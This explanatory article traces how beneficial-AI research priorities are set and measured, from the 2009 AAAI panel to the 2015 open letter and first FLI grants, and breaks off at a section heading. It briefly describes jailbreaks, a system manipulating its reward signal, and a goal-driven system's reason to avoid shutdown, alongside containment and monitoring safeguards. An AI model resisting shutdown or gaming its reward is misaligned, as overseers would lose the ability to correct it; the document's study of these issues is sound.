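# How research priorities for beneficial AI are set and how progress on them is tracked

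## What research priorities are and who sets them

A research priority is a question or area that someone with influence or money thinks should get more work than it now gets. Scientists, foundations, companies and governments have all drawn up priorities for artificial intelligence (AI) research in the hope of getting "beneficial AI", meaning AI that does people good. Some publish priority statements, which list the research they want and often carry many signatures. Others write research agendas, which set out connected problems, usually ones the writers plan to work on themselves, and give a reason why solving them would help.

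Most of these documents are about preventing harm, and a few terms recur in them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. An aligned system pursues what its designers or users intend. A robust system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar conditions, including under attack. A beneficial system leaves people better off, though people dispute what counts as better off and who should decide.

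A system can have some of these properties without the others. A voice-cloning tool that works perfectly for a fraudster is aligned with its user and may be very robust, but it is still harmful. A chatbot that refuses every request is safe but helps nobody. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) says that developers who equate safety with a system working as intended miss the harm that a well-meant specification can do. *Positive Alignment* (2026) distinguishes preventing harm, which it calls "negative alignment", from developing AI for human flourishing.

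Because "alignment" is loosely defined, funders can spend money on work they did not mean to support. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes competing definitions, one of which counts a system as aligned whenever it reliably carries out the tasks people give it. Under that definition, a grant for alignment could pay for capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more.

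### Why the market leaves gaps

Companies pay for safety research when it helps them sell their products. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked at three incentives: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Their example of usefulness is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers that people prefer. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, and it also made chatbots more helpful. Other topics lacked such incentives. Delaney and colleagues thought that research on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another might move slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics took it up.

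*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that each AI company is tempted to wait for others to pay for safety, because it bears the full cost of its own measures but captures only part of the benefit. A public good is something nobody can be excluded from and one person's use doesn't diminish, such as a stable climate. The problem is especially bad for research, because a company pays upfront for findings that also benefit its rivals. This is the standard argument for public research grants, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies it to exploratory AI safety work. Many of the people AI harms are also not the developer's customers. Bengio and colleagues cite the victims of fake intimate images, whose suffering is not included in the cost of making the product.

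The size of the gap depends on who pays when something goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a booking chatbot. Accidents cost the agencies money, and both they and the provider can invest in making the language model safer. Competition generally drives the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may spend too little, because the access fees it negotiates give it only part of the value its safety work creates.

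For catastrophic risks, which Tsoy leaves out, competition may have the opposite effect. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled firms racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. UChicago News summarises their working paper in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In the model, as more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. Staying out doesn't protect a firm from a catastrophe, so it may as well compete. Both this result and Tsoy's are theoretical, and this one assumes that coming first is enormously valuable. Together, they suggest that a market can deal with problems like a chatbot giving bad advice on cancellations and still neglect catastrophic risks.

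Companies also have little reason to study or publicise findings that could hurt sales of a product already in use, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). But a blogger argues in *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* that commercial reasons to invest in safety have grown much stronger since the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI system hacked a company. Companies may therefore now fund some topics that depended on donors a few years ago.

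### Who holds which lever

Professional societies, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, run conferences and journals. They rarely have much money to give, but they can convene a panel of respected people and help make a topic respectable to publish on.

Philanthropies set research priorities, and they can fund work that no customer or voter has asked for. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the charity evaluator GiveWell listed the options as technical research; work in law, ethics, economics and policy; and education related to all of these.

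Besides doing their own research, AI companies shape what outside researchers study by deciding what to let them see. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Outside researchers can seldom build such systems themselves, so they depend on the companies for access.

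Governments can influence research through financial incentives and legal obligations. Bengio and colleagues mention tax credits, public procurement and commitments to buy products that do not yet exist, as well as liability rules that hold someone responsible for harm. Governments also commission research directly. The US defence research agency DARPA, for example, is funding a project to translate old software from the programming language C into Rust, which would remove a whole class of security flaws. Governments can also bring rivals together, as Singapore did in May 2026 with scientists, developers and officials from 13 countries.

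Individual researchers mainly control how they spend their own time. This gives them considerable influence, because a grant achieves very little if no competent person wants to work on the problem it funds. Researchers also write the agendas, review the proposals, and decide whether to sign statements.

### From a worry to fewer failures

In the simplest case, a research priority takes effect through a series of steps, any of which can fail. People worried about a kind of harm write it into a priority statement. A funder takes up part of the statement and issues a request for proposals, a public call that describes the work it will pay for and invites researchers to apply. The funder awards grants, the grantees publish papers or tools, and developers adopt them. AI systems then fail less often or do less damage. The 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI and the call for proposals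 that followed it are an early example of the first few steps.

Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) drew on existing reports to draft *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting in Singapore. They sent the draft to a steering committee and every participant, and revised it over several rounds to capture points of broad agreement. This procedure is good at finding what most experts accept, but it will tend to leave out concerns that a few people hold strongly and the rest reject, and it cannot include concerns that nobody present has. The document also deliberately excludes some topics, including AI policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

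A statement of research priorities does not commit anyone to fund the research. Casper and colleagues write that they hope theirs can inform research funding, and the signatories of any such document can do little more than that. Broad priorities are harder for funders to act on. GiveWell called the 2015 agenda "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations", and could not tell how far the letter's signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, which was one item among many. When a list is broad enough for nearly everyone to sign, funders still have to make most of the choices themselves.

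Funding may change research less than it seems to. Applicants can relabel work they would have done anyway to fit a funded priority, or the funder may pay for something a company was about to do. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore companies' plans might duplicate their efforts, and the blogger on equilibrium makes much the same point about safety work that an AI company could plausibly produce within a couple of months. A grant's effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, and nobody observes the latter.

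Grants can also fail to produce public knowledge. Some research does not work out, and some succeeds but stays private. Delaney and colleagues note that a method can make systems both safer and more capable, so publishing it helps competitors, and that papers on defences may help attackers get past them. Results also stay private for more mundane reasons, such as researchers not wanting to write a paper.

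The last step, getting developers to use the research, may be the weakest. Casper and colleagues state that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives for developers to use them. This is expert judgement, as they give no count of such incidents. In the case of AI-made images of child sexual abuse, they call the science "comparatively mature". The field lacks common standards, adoption, and safeguards that people cannot easily remove, and more papers on detecting such images would do little to provide them.

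Two more radical doubts bear on the same link. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that even aligned systems could do harm together, through feedback among many machines and people that no test of a single system would reveal. The equilibrium post argues that small, visible failures frighten companies and governments into spending more on safety, so research that prevents those failures may displace the spending they would have provoked. The post describes its model as simplified and exempts long-shot research whose success would not hide any warning signs. The argument seems too strong as a general rule, since it needs companies and governments to respond by about the right amount, but it shows why a drop in incidents is not automatically a gain.

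### Choosing between problems

Somebody at the funding stage has to rank problems that have little in common. Many philanthropic funders in this field use three factors. Importance is how much good solving a problem would do, tractability is how far extra resources would advance it, and neglectedness is how few resources it already has. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits the idea to Holden Karnofsky and the quantitative version to Owen Cotton-Barratt. In that version the factors multiply:

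good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

"% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave good done per extra dollar. In a hypothetical example, a funder has $100,000 and is considering two problems.

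| | Voice-cloning fraud | Wrong drug doses from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed each year | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Current research spending | $100 million | $5 million |
| Importance: people spared per 1% solved | 2,000 | 500 |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more resources | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % more resources per extra $100,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
| People spared per extra $100,000 | 40 | 100 |

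The drug-dose problem is a quarter of the size and half as tractable, but money spent on it achieves two and a half times as much because so few people are working on it. Cotton-Barratt reached nearly the same result with a separate model that gives the benefit of investing now as kB/z, where k is tractability, B is the size of the benefit, and z is the investment so far. For the drug-dose problem, that is 0.1 × 50,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or one person spared per $1,000, which agrees with the table.

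In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says past spending matters because people take the best opportunities first, so additional money has diminishing returns. It adds that neglect is a good sign only if others have stayed away for bad reasons, rather than, for example, because the problem is hopeless.

The answer is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. 80,000 Hours considers tractability usually the hardest factor to score, because it requires predicting the future. If a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.02% of the drug-dose problem instead of 0.1%, the figure falls from 100 people to 20 and the ranking reverses. The figure also falls to 20 if companies are about to put in another $20 million, which is one reason to find out what they are planning. A narrow, well-chosen problem tends to score higher than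 a broad one, so an advocate can improve a score by redefining the problem.

*Against neglectedness* objects that if nobody has spent anything on a problem, any spending is an infinite percentage increase, so tractability is undefined. It also argues that the equation's middle terms cancel, which makes it just a longer way of writing "good done per extra dollar". The first point is correct, and 80,000 Hours avoids the problem in practice by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. The second point is less decisive. Although multiplying the three terms adds no information, nobody can look up the good done per dollar, and three rough estimates that people can debate separately may be better than one unsupported number.

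### Measuring what happened

After awarding a grant, a funder wants to know what it achieved. Input measures record what goes into research, such as the dollars granted for defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round an AI system's safeguards. Output measures record what the research produces, such as the number of papers describing new defences. Outcome measures record what changes in the world, such as whether attackers now get harmful help from public AI systems less often.

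Official statisticians have long measured inputs and outputs. Statistics Canada's *Science and Technology* treats money invested in research and development as an input and the number of innovations researchers produce as an output. *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014), from the US National Academies, separates all such counting from the evaluation of how research ultimately affects society. Whether a result is an output or an outcome can depend on the funder's purpose, as the US government text *Performance Measures* notes about federal agencies. A newly trained safety researcher is an outcome for a programme that exists to train people, but at most an output for one that exists to prevent accidents.

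Counting AI safety papers requires a definition of AI safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI publications, found no authoritative definition and wrote its own: work aimed at getting AI systems to do their intended job in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on bias and on explaining AI decisions, but excludes general improvements in accuracy, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and research agendas themselves. Nor can an unrelated paper be relabelled as safety research just by adding a short impact assessment. ETO tells readers to treat its totals as estimates, since another reasonable definition would give different ones. Measures of outcomes, such as the number of jailbreaks, can change for reasons other than research. Jailbreaks may become rarer because a company withdrew a product, or more common because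 more people are trying them, and neither change would show what effect the research had.

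## From the AAAI panel to the 2015 open letter (2008–2015)

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on how AI might affect society in the long run. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel of 25 leading AI researchers, who included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz. AAAI asked them to review fears that people could lose control of intelligent machines, examine economic, legal and ethical problems, and consider what researchers might do in advance about any of these issues.

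Horvitz wanted the field to respond to ideas that were spreading outside it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed one of them, the "intelligence explosion", in which machines clever enough to design better machines would set off a rapid chain of improvement. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised a related idea, the "singularity", the point at which smarter-than-human machines would change the world so fast that the human era ends. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement".

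### What the panel concluded

The panellists talked by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA, after halting some of their own experiments. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) acknowledged the symbolism but played down the parallel. They wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI's progress had been "relatively graceful" and AI scientists openly called its pace somewhat disappointing.

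One subgroup studied the pace of AI and fears about control. It doubted that an intelligence explosion or a singularity would happen, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Its members wanted to tell the public how unlikely they found these outcomes and to draw attention back to nearer problems. But they agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex systems, to avoid unexpected results. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguish its possible forms, to make it easier to judge how likely each was.

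Horvitz and Selman give almost no argument for the scepticism; the closest is their remark about disappointing progress. If that was the main reason for the panel's confidence, a few years of fast progress would be enough to end it, as happened with many researchers.

A second subgroup looked for "rough edges" that research could smooth in the shorter term. It asked for more work on using AI to protect privacy and on helping people and machines work together, including passing control smoothly between a person and an automated system and building machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. The subgroup also worried that criminals and hostile governments might use malicious software that learns about a person over a long period and then secretly acts against them. Such software would be a modest extension of existing computer viruses. The panel knew of no such attack,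 but it wanted research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection to start before there was evidence of one.

The remaining subgroup considered law and ethics. It asked who is liable when an autonomous system makes a serious and unforeseen mistake, for instance in choosing a medical treatment or aiming a weapon. It also asked what happens to people who deal with machines that appear to care about them but don't. The subgroup wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to help answer these questions.

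The panel had no money to distribute, and its interim report did not rank its requests. But Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that the meeting made him want to be more outspoken, especially about the data companies were collecting on people's private lives. Horvitz and Selman promised a final report, but researchers who cited the panel in 2015 were still citing the interim one.

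### What had changed by 2014

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a January 2015 talk, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. Warnings had come from outside the field, and AI researchers had found them alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

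Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had finally started to work, after more than 50 years. Researchers had long worked on methods for planning, reasoning and making decisions, but these methods needed a description of the surroundings, and robots could not really see or hear. Selman's example was Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, which he said drove around "blind". Once a system could recognise objects and speech, researchers could connect it to decades of existing techniques. The perception breakthrough came from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed computers several orders of magnitude more powerful than those available then. Selman noted that researchers in the field had not predicted this, and that many had given up on neural networks. An expert panel in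 2009 was therefore poorly placed to forecast the pace of AI.

Horvitz had meanwhile decided that one year was too short for the questions his panel had raised. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) proposed a programme to study them repeatedly over a century. Stanford University accepted the proposal in June 2014. A standing committee with rotating members would recruit a new study panel every five years, and Stanford would keep a public archive so that later panels could build on the work of earlier ones.

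The memo lists 18 topics, including neuroscience, the use of AI in elections, and the loss of control of AI systems. On the last of these, Horvitz asked whether a dangerous superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) was possible, how it might come about, and what research would help. He thought such studies could show either that the feared outcomes were infeasible or how to make them less likely, and that anxieties deserved a response "even if they are unwarranted". He also expected delays in putting useful AI to work, in hospitals for example, to remain a bigger problem than the concerns some people had voiced, so he considered these delays a research priority too.

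The study began in December 2014. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, recall that the organisers had expected several years to prepare, but AI was entering daily life too quickly for that. A panel of 17 published the first report in September 2016. It covered eight areas of life in North American cities, left out military uses, and gave little weight to views the panel considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. On research, the panel asked governments and companies to spend more on interdisciplinary teams studying AI's effects on society. Two years later, Grosz and Stone still called a general-purpose AI capability "science fiction". By November 2026, when the third report came out, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarised its finding as a technology that had outpaced both expectations and governance.

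The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine much more capable than people could pursue almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. The book became a New York Times bestseller, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar bios* (2017). Also in 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article warning that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all", as quoted in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015).

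Very few people were doing technical work on the problem. *An Astounding Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, puts the number working full-time on alignment in mid-2014 at fewer than five. MIRI was doing some of this work itself, so the figure probably reflects a narrow idea of what counted. Its researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote a technical research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and MIRI prepared a set of papers to go with it. The papers covered how an idealised, very capable machine should reason about a world that contains the machine itself, how it could trust a successor it designed, how it could learn what people value, and how people could correct it if it learned badly. Most AI researchers in 2014 had never worked on anything like this, and MIRI wrote the papers partly to explain it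 to them at a conference the following January.

### Three days in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, held that conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge helped pay for it. The organising committee included Horvitz, Selman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig. About 70 researchers came. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people could speak freely.

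The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme, which had separate sessions on economics, on law and ethics, on how and when people might create human-level AI, and on the question "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". A typical session had a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel discussion. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke on the intelligence explosion. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, remarked that it was unusual for someone as famous as Musk to address a meeting on AI ethics. Participants also had two hours each afternoon for smaller discussions on the beach.

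Accounts of the mood at the meeting differ in emphasis, though they may both be true. In MIRI's account, its representative expected to have to defend the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but found rapid agreement that many challenges lay ahead. Selman told the same audience that there was "no consensus on what should be done". He explained why AI was harder to deal with than recombinant DNA had been. The biologists' experiments carried immediate risks, which physical containment greatly reduced. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, already existed or had ordinary uses. He thought it more promising to agree on safeguards, such as provable limits on what a system can do, or separate AI modules that watch over a running system. These safeguards were topics for research, and nearly everyone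 at the meeting could support a request for research.

### The short-term priorities

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drafted a short open letter and a longer document to accompany it. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) divides the research into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term priorities begin with economics, where the goal is to get the most economic benefit from AI while limiting harms such as unemployment and inequality. Economists could forecast which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what will happen to wages. They could also look for markets that AI might disrupt, such as insurance, and compare policies such as retraining, changes to the minimum wage and a basic income. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggest studying groups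 who have lived well without needing to work, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar, to learn what distinguishes leisure from unemployment. They also ask whether GDP per person would still be a useful measure in a heavily automated economy.

The section on law and ethics covers how rules and professional norms should treat machines that act with some autonomy. In one of its examples, self-driving cars halve the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on US roads, and their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. The open questions include what kind of liability law would let society have the safer cars, and how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage to property. For autonomous weapons, the questions are whether they can comply with humanitarian law and, if countries want a ban, whether anyone can define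 "autonomy" precisely enough to enforce one. Other questions concern privacy, the duties of computer scientists, and how to judge a proposed policy, for example by whether anyone can verify compliance.

The third short-term area, computer science, has four parts. The long-term priorities have the same four parts, with harder versions of the problems.

| Area | Guiding question | Short-term example | Long-term counterpart |
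|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a self-driving car's software obeys formal rules | Proving things about a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Giving a cleaning robot the correct goal | Giving a very capable system goals that match human values |
| Security | How can we stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system? | Removing flaws that hackers exploit | Containing a system that may itself behave badly |
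| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" | Handing a car back to its driver | Building a system that lets people switch it off |

Verification means showing, ideally by mathematical proof, that a system meets a formal requirement. Programmers had already done this for an entire operating-system kernel, the core program that manages a computer. An AI system such as a robot is harder to verify because it works in surroundings its designer only partly knows. One way around this is to prove only that the system acts correctly given what it knows, so the proof doesn't need a model of the whole world.

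Systems that learn bring another difficulty, because the designer does not write the final rules. Learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the system will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases". In the simplest textbook version, a learner chooses from a finite set H of possible rules, one of which is perfect. The guarantee then holds if the number of training examples n satisfies:

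n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

A learner with a million on–off parameters has 2^1,000,000 possible rules. By this formula, it needs about 69 million examples for a 99% chance that its error rate is below 1%. The guarantee also applies only if the training examples are drawn independently from the same conditions the system will face in use, and conditions on roads and in hospitals change. This is why Russell, Dewey and Tegmark call the settings of such results somewhat unrealistic and the sample sizes prohibitive.

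"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives less space to security and control. On security, it calls for software without flaws like Heartbleed, a bug that exposed private data on many websites in 2014, and predicts that AI will help both attackers and defenders. On control, it distinguishes a human "in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve each action, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. This needs research because a person may technically be in charge but unable to do anything useful in time, as when a car returns control to an inattentive driver.

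### The robot vacuum and the missing definition

Validity is about systems that do exactly what the designer specified and still do the wrong thing. The document takes its example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A designer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot is able to empty its dirt container. Its best strategy is to suck up the dirt, dump it on the floor and suck it up again, which increases the amount it collects without making the floor any cleaner. A proof that the robot maximises the dirt it collects would be correct but useless to the owner, because the designer should have specified a clean floor instead.

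Russell, Dewey and Tegmark explain the general problem by noting that a proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A proven system can therefore still fail in two ways. The assumptions may be false in the real world, as when a car's designer assumes that its cameras always work, or the requirements may be wrong, as with the vacuum cleaner.

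People want a proof that the system is beneficial. A designer can prove that a system meets a formal requirement, but also needs to know that meeting the requirement makes the outcome beneficial, and nobody can prove that without a formal definition of "beneficial". The paper concludes that "it is not possible to verify the specification". This is true as stated, but the lack of a definition is only part of the difficulty. If the designer had a formal definition to use as the requirement, no proof could show that it captured what people mean by the word. For example, a robot required to keep the floor clean might do so by locking the family out of the room. Writing better specifications and testing them helps, but at some point people have to judge whether they like the result. Later researchers nevertheless tried to define benefit in ways a machine could use.

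The phrase "robust and beneficial" is therefore less precise than it looks. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* defines "robust" as meaning that the benefits are guaranteed, and adds that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". But a system can do what its user wants without being beneficial, as the fraudster's voice-cloning tool does, and the document does not specify who "we" are.

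### The case for long-term research

The long-term part concerns systems that could learn about as broadly as people do and outperform them at most mental tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark don't predict such systems, but they write that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of them in the foreseeable future is negligible. They also recall experts who dismissed technologies too soon, such as the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a later version for *AI Magazine*, adds that this was less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Such stories show that eminent scientists can be wrong but not how often, and one could as easily collect stories of AI researchers who promised too much.

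"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compares spending on research to buying home insurance. People insure their houses although a fire is unlikely, because the loss would be large and the premium is modest. Similarly, the paper argues that the probability of very capable AI "need not be high, merely non-negligible", to justify a modest investment in making it robust.

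The comparison hides an assumption. An insurer pays out after a fire, but research may achieve nothing. A fuller version would say that research is worth its cost c if

p × r × L > c

where p is the probability of a disaster without the research, L is the loss it would cause, and r is the share of the expected loss that the research would prevent. Take a 1% chance of losing $100 trillion, and suppose that a research programme would reduce the expected loss by 0.01%. The programme is worth up to $100 million. If nobody yet knows how to do useful research on the problem, r may be close to zero and the case collapses, however large the loss. The analogy also gives no help in choosing between projects, which depends on how r differs from one to another. It does work against anyone who thinks that a low probability is by itself a reason to spend nothing, and this was a common reaction to talk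 of superintelligence.

Long-term verification includes a problem from MIRI's work on systems that redesign themselves. Suppose a system will replace itself only with a successor it can prove safe. If the successor will act on its own proofs, the original must first prove that those proofs are trustworthy. But if both use the same formal system, the original would have to prove that system's reliability from within, which Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out for any consistent formal system rich enough to include arithmetic. The original could accept a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" left open whether the problem could be overcome and whether other verification methods would meet similar ones.

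In its discussion of validity, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" expresses doubt that anyone can write down human preferences for a machine that acts in many areas of life. Even a literal rendering of an entire body of law was far beyond the technology of 2015, and it would work badly because legislators expect people to apply the law with some flexibility. If a system is instead rewarded for good behaviour, a clever enough one may manipulate the reward signal. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants by watching what they do. The paper also asks how a concept learned from ordinary examples will carry over to a radically new situation.

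Long-term security would include "containers", restricted environments for systems that nobody yet trusts. Long-term control starts from the problem that a system that chooses whatever best completes its task has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish the task once someone turns it off. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark use the term "corrigible" for systems that do not behave this way, and they considered the problem tractable. They also suggest experiments on simple systems to see when goals like gathering resources appear. They then introduce the intelligence explosion mostly through quotations, first the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" and its wish for more research, and then Horvitz's questions from the Stanford memo.

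### Signing together

The letter came out on 11 January 2015. Galef (2015) announced it for the institute that day in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced the text under the same date. The institute's page for the letter now shows 28 October 2015, which cannot be when it first appeared. CSER counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. The Future of Humanity Institute soon reported more than 5,000 signatures, and the total on the letter's page eventually reached 11,251.

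The letter itself, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends expanded research to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial. It does not mention superintelligence or extinction. Its mild wording did not reflect a lack of concern from Russell and Tegmark, two of its drafters, who had co-written the much starker article of 2014. At least eight members of the sceptical AAAI panel signed the letter, including both chairs. Other signatories included Bostrom; Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI; and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a prominent sceptic about the danger of superintelligent machines.

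The accompanying document made this easier. It presented its topics as examples, warned repeatedly against reading them as an exhaustive list, and gave no ranking, budget or dates. It used the same four headings for both periods, so someone who cared only about self-driving cars could support verification alongside someone who feared an intelligence explosion. Even the insurance argument requires only that the probability not be negligible, which someone who puts it at one in a thousand can accept as readily as someone who puts it at nine in ten.

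The signers held very different views. Selman told Popular Science (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015) that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us", and that studying it was a job for "a few people". He was himself interested in systems that reach a broad goal by a route nobody anticipated. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that human-level AI was at least decades away, but argued that researchers would need all of that time. MIRI predicted that some people would later trace the beginnings of AI alignment as a field to the meeting in Puerto Rico.

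Not all of these people would have signed a letter with more specific demands. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025, for example, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Somebody who thinks superintelligence is a distraction would have little reason to sign that. In 2015 the organisers mainly needed to show that respectable AI researchers thought the subject worth studying, and a broad letter was a sensible way to do it. MIRI reported that major AI conferences were holding sessions on safety for the first time. The letter did not cause all of this, since the research document already cites papers for AAAI's 2015 workshop on ethics. The workshop's organisers had therefore begun before the letter appeared.

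This breadth caused problems, and the first was misunderstanding by the press. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, Statt (2015) wrote for CNET that the signers were pledging to keep AI from growing beyond humanity's control. BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* summarized the letter fairly under a headline that contradicted it, and added Hawking's separate warning that AI could end the human race. In the letter, the signers called for more research and didn't propose restraining any. They took no position on the most dramatic question, so journalists filled the gap with the opinions of the most famous signers. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, told Popular Science that she had wanted to show AI researchers as responsible people, and was alarmed that the coverage was almost entirely about superintelligence. Some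 critics called the research agenda "anti-AI", a description that Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest".

GiveWell ran into a more lasting problem, which was that nobody could tell from 11,251 names how many people wanted research on shutdown, on wages or on both, or how they would trade one against the other. The list of research questions also gave no way to measure progress, because it doesn't say what would count as an answer to most of its dozens of questions. Anyone who wants to know how those questions stand today has to invent the tests. An unranked list also makes it easier to relabel existing work as research on beneficial AI, since a great deal of work in computer security, economics or robotics already fitted one of its headings.

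Within days of the letter, Musk pledged $10 million for grants that the Future of Life Institute would administer. Popular Science had just reported that the institute saw no particular urgency in the question of superintelligence. It added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on the question. The institute then had to choose which of the document's many examples to fund.

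## The first grant programme and its results (2015–2017)

The Future of Life Institute issued its request for proposals on 22 January 2015, a week after Elon Musk pledged the $10 million. It planned to give out about $6 million in this first round and to spend the rest on whichever areas proved most promising. Researchers at universities and other non-profits could apply for money to run a project for up to three years or to start a research centre on AI policy. The priorities document that accompanied the open letter gave examples of suitable topics, but any project that focused on making AI more robust or beneficial, as opposed to more capable, was eligible, according to the institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015).

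The institute promised to rate proposals by their "expected positive impact per dollar". One of its criteria was the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding, so a project that was unlikely to succeed could still win a grant if success would be important enough. The institute also wanted research that nobody else would fund, and warned that proposals suited to its grants would generally be unsuitable for funding from companies or the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government research funder.

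### From 300 applications to 37 grants

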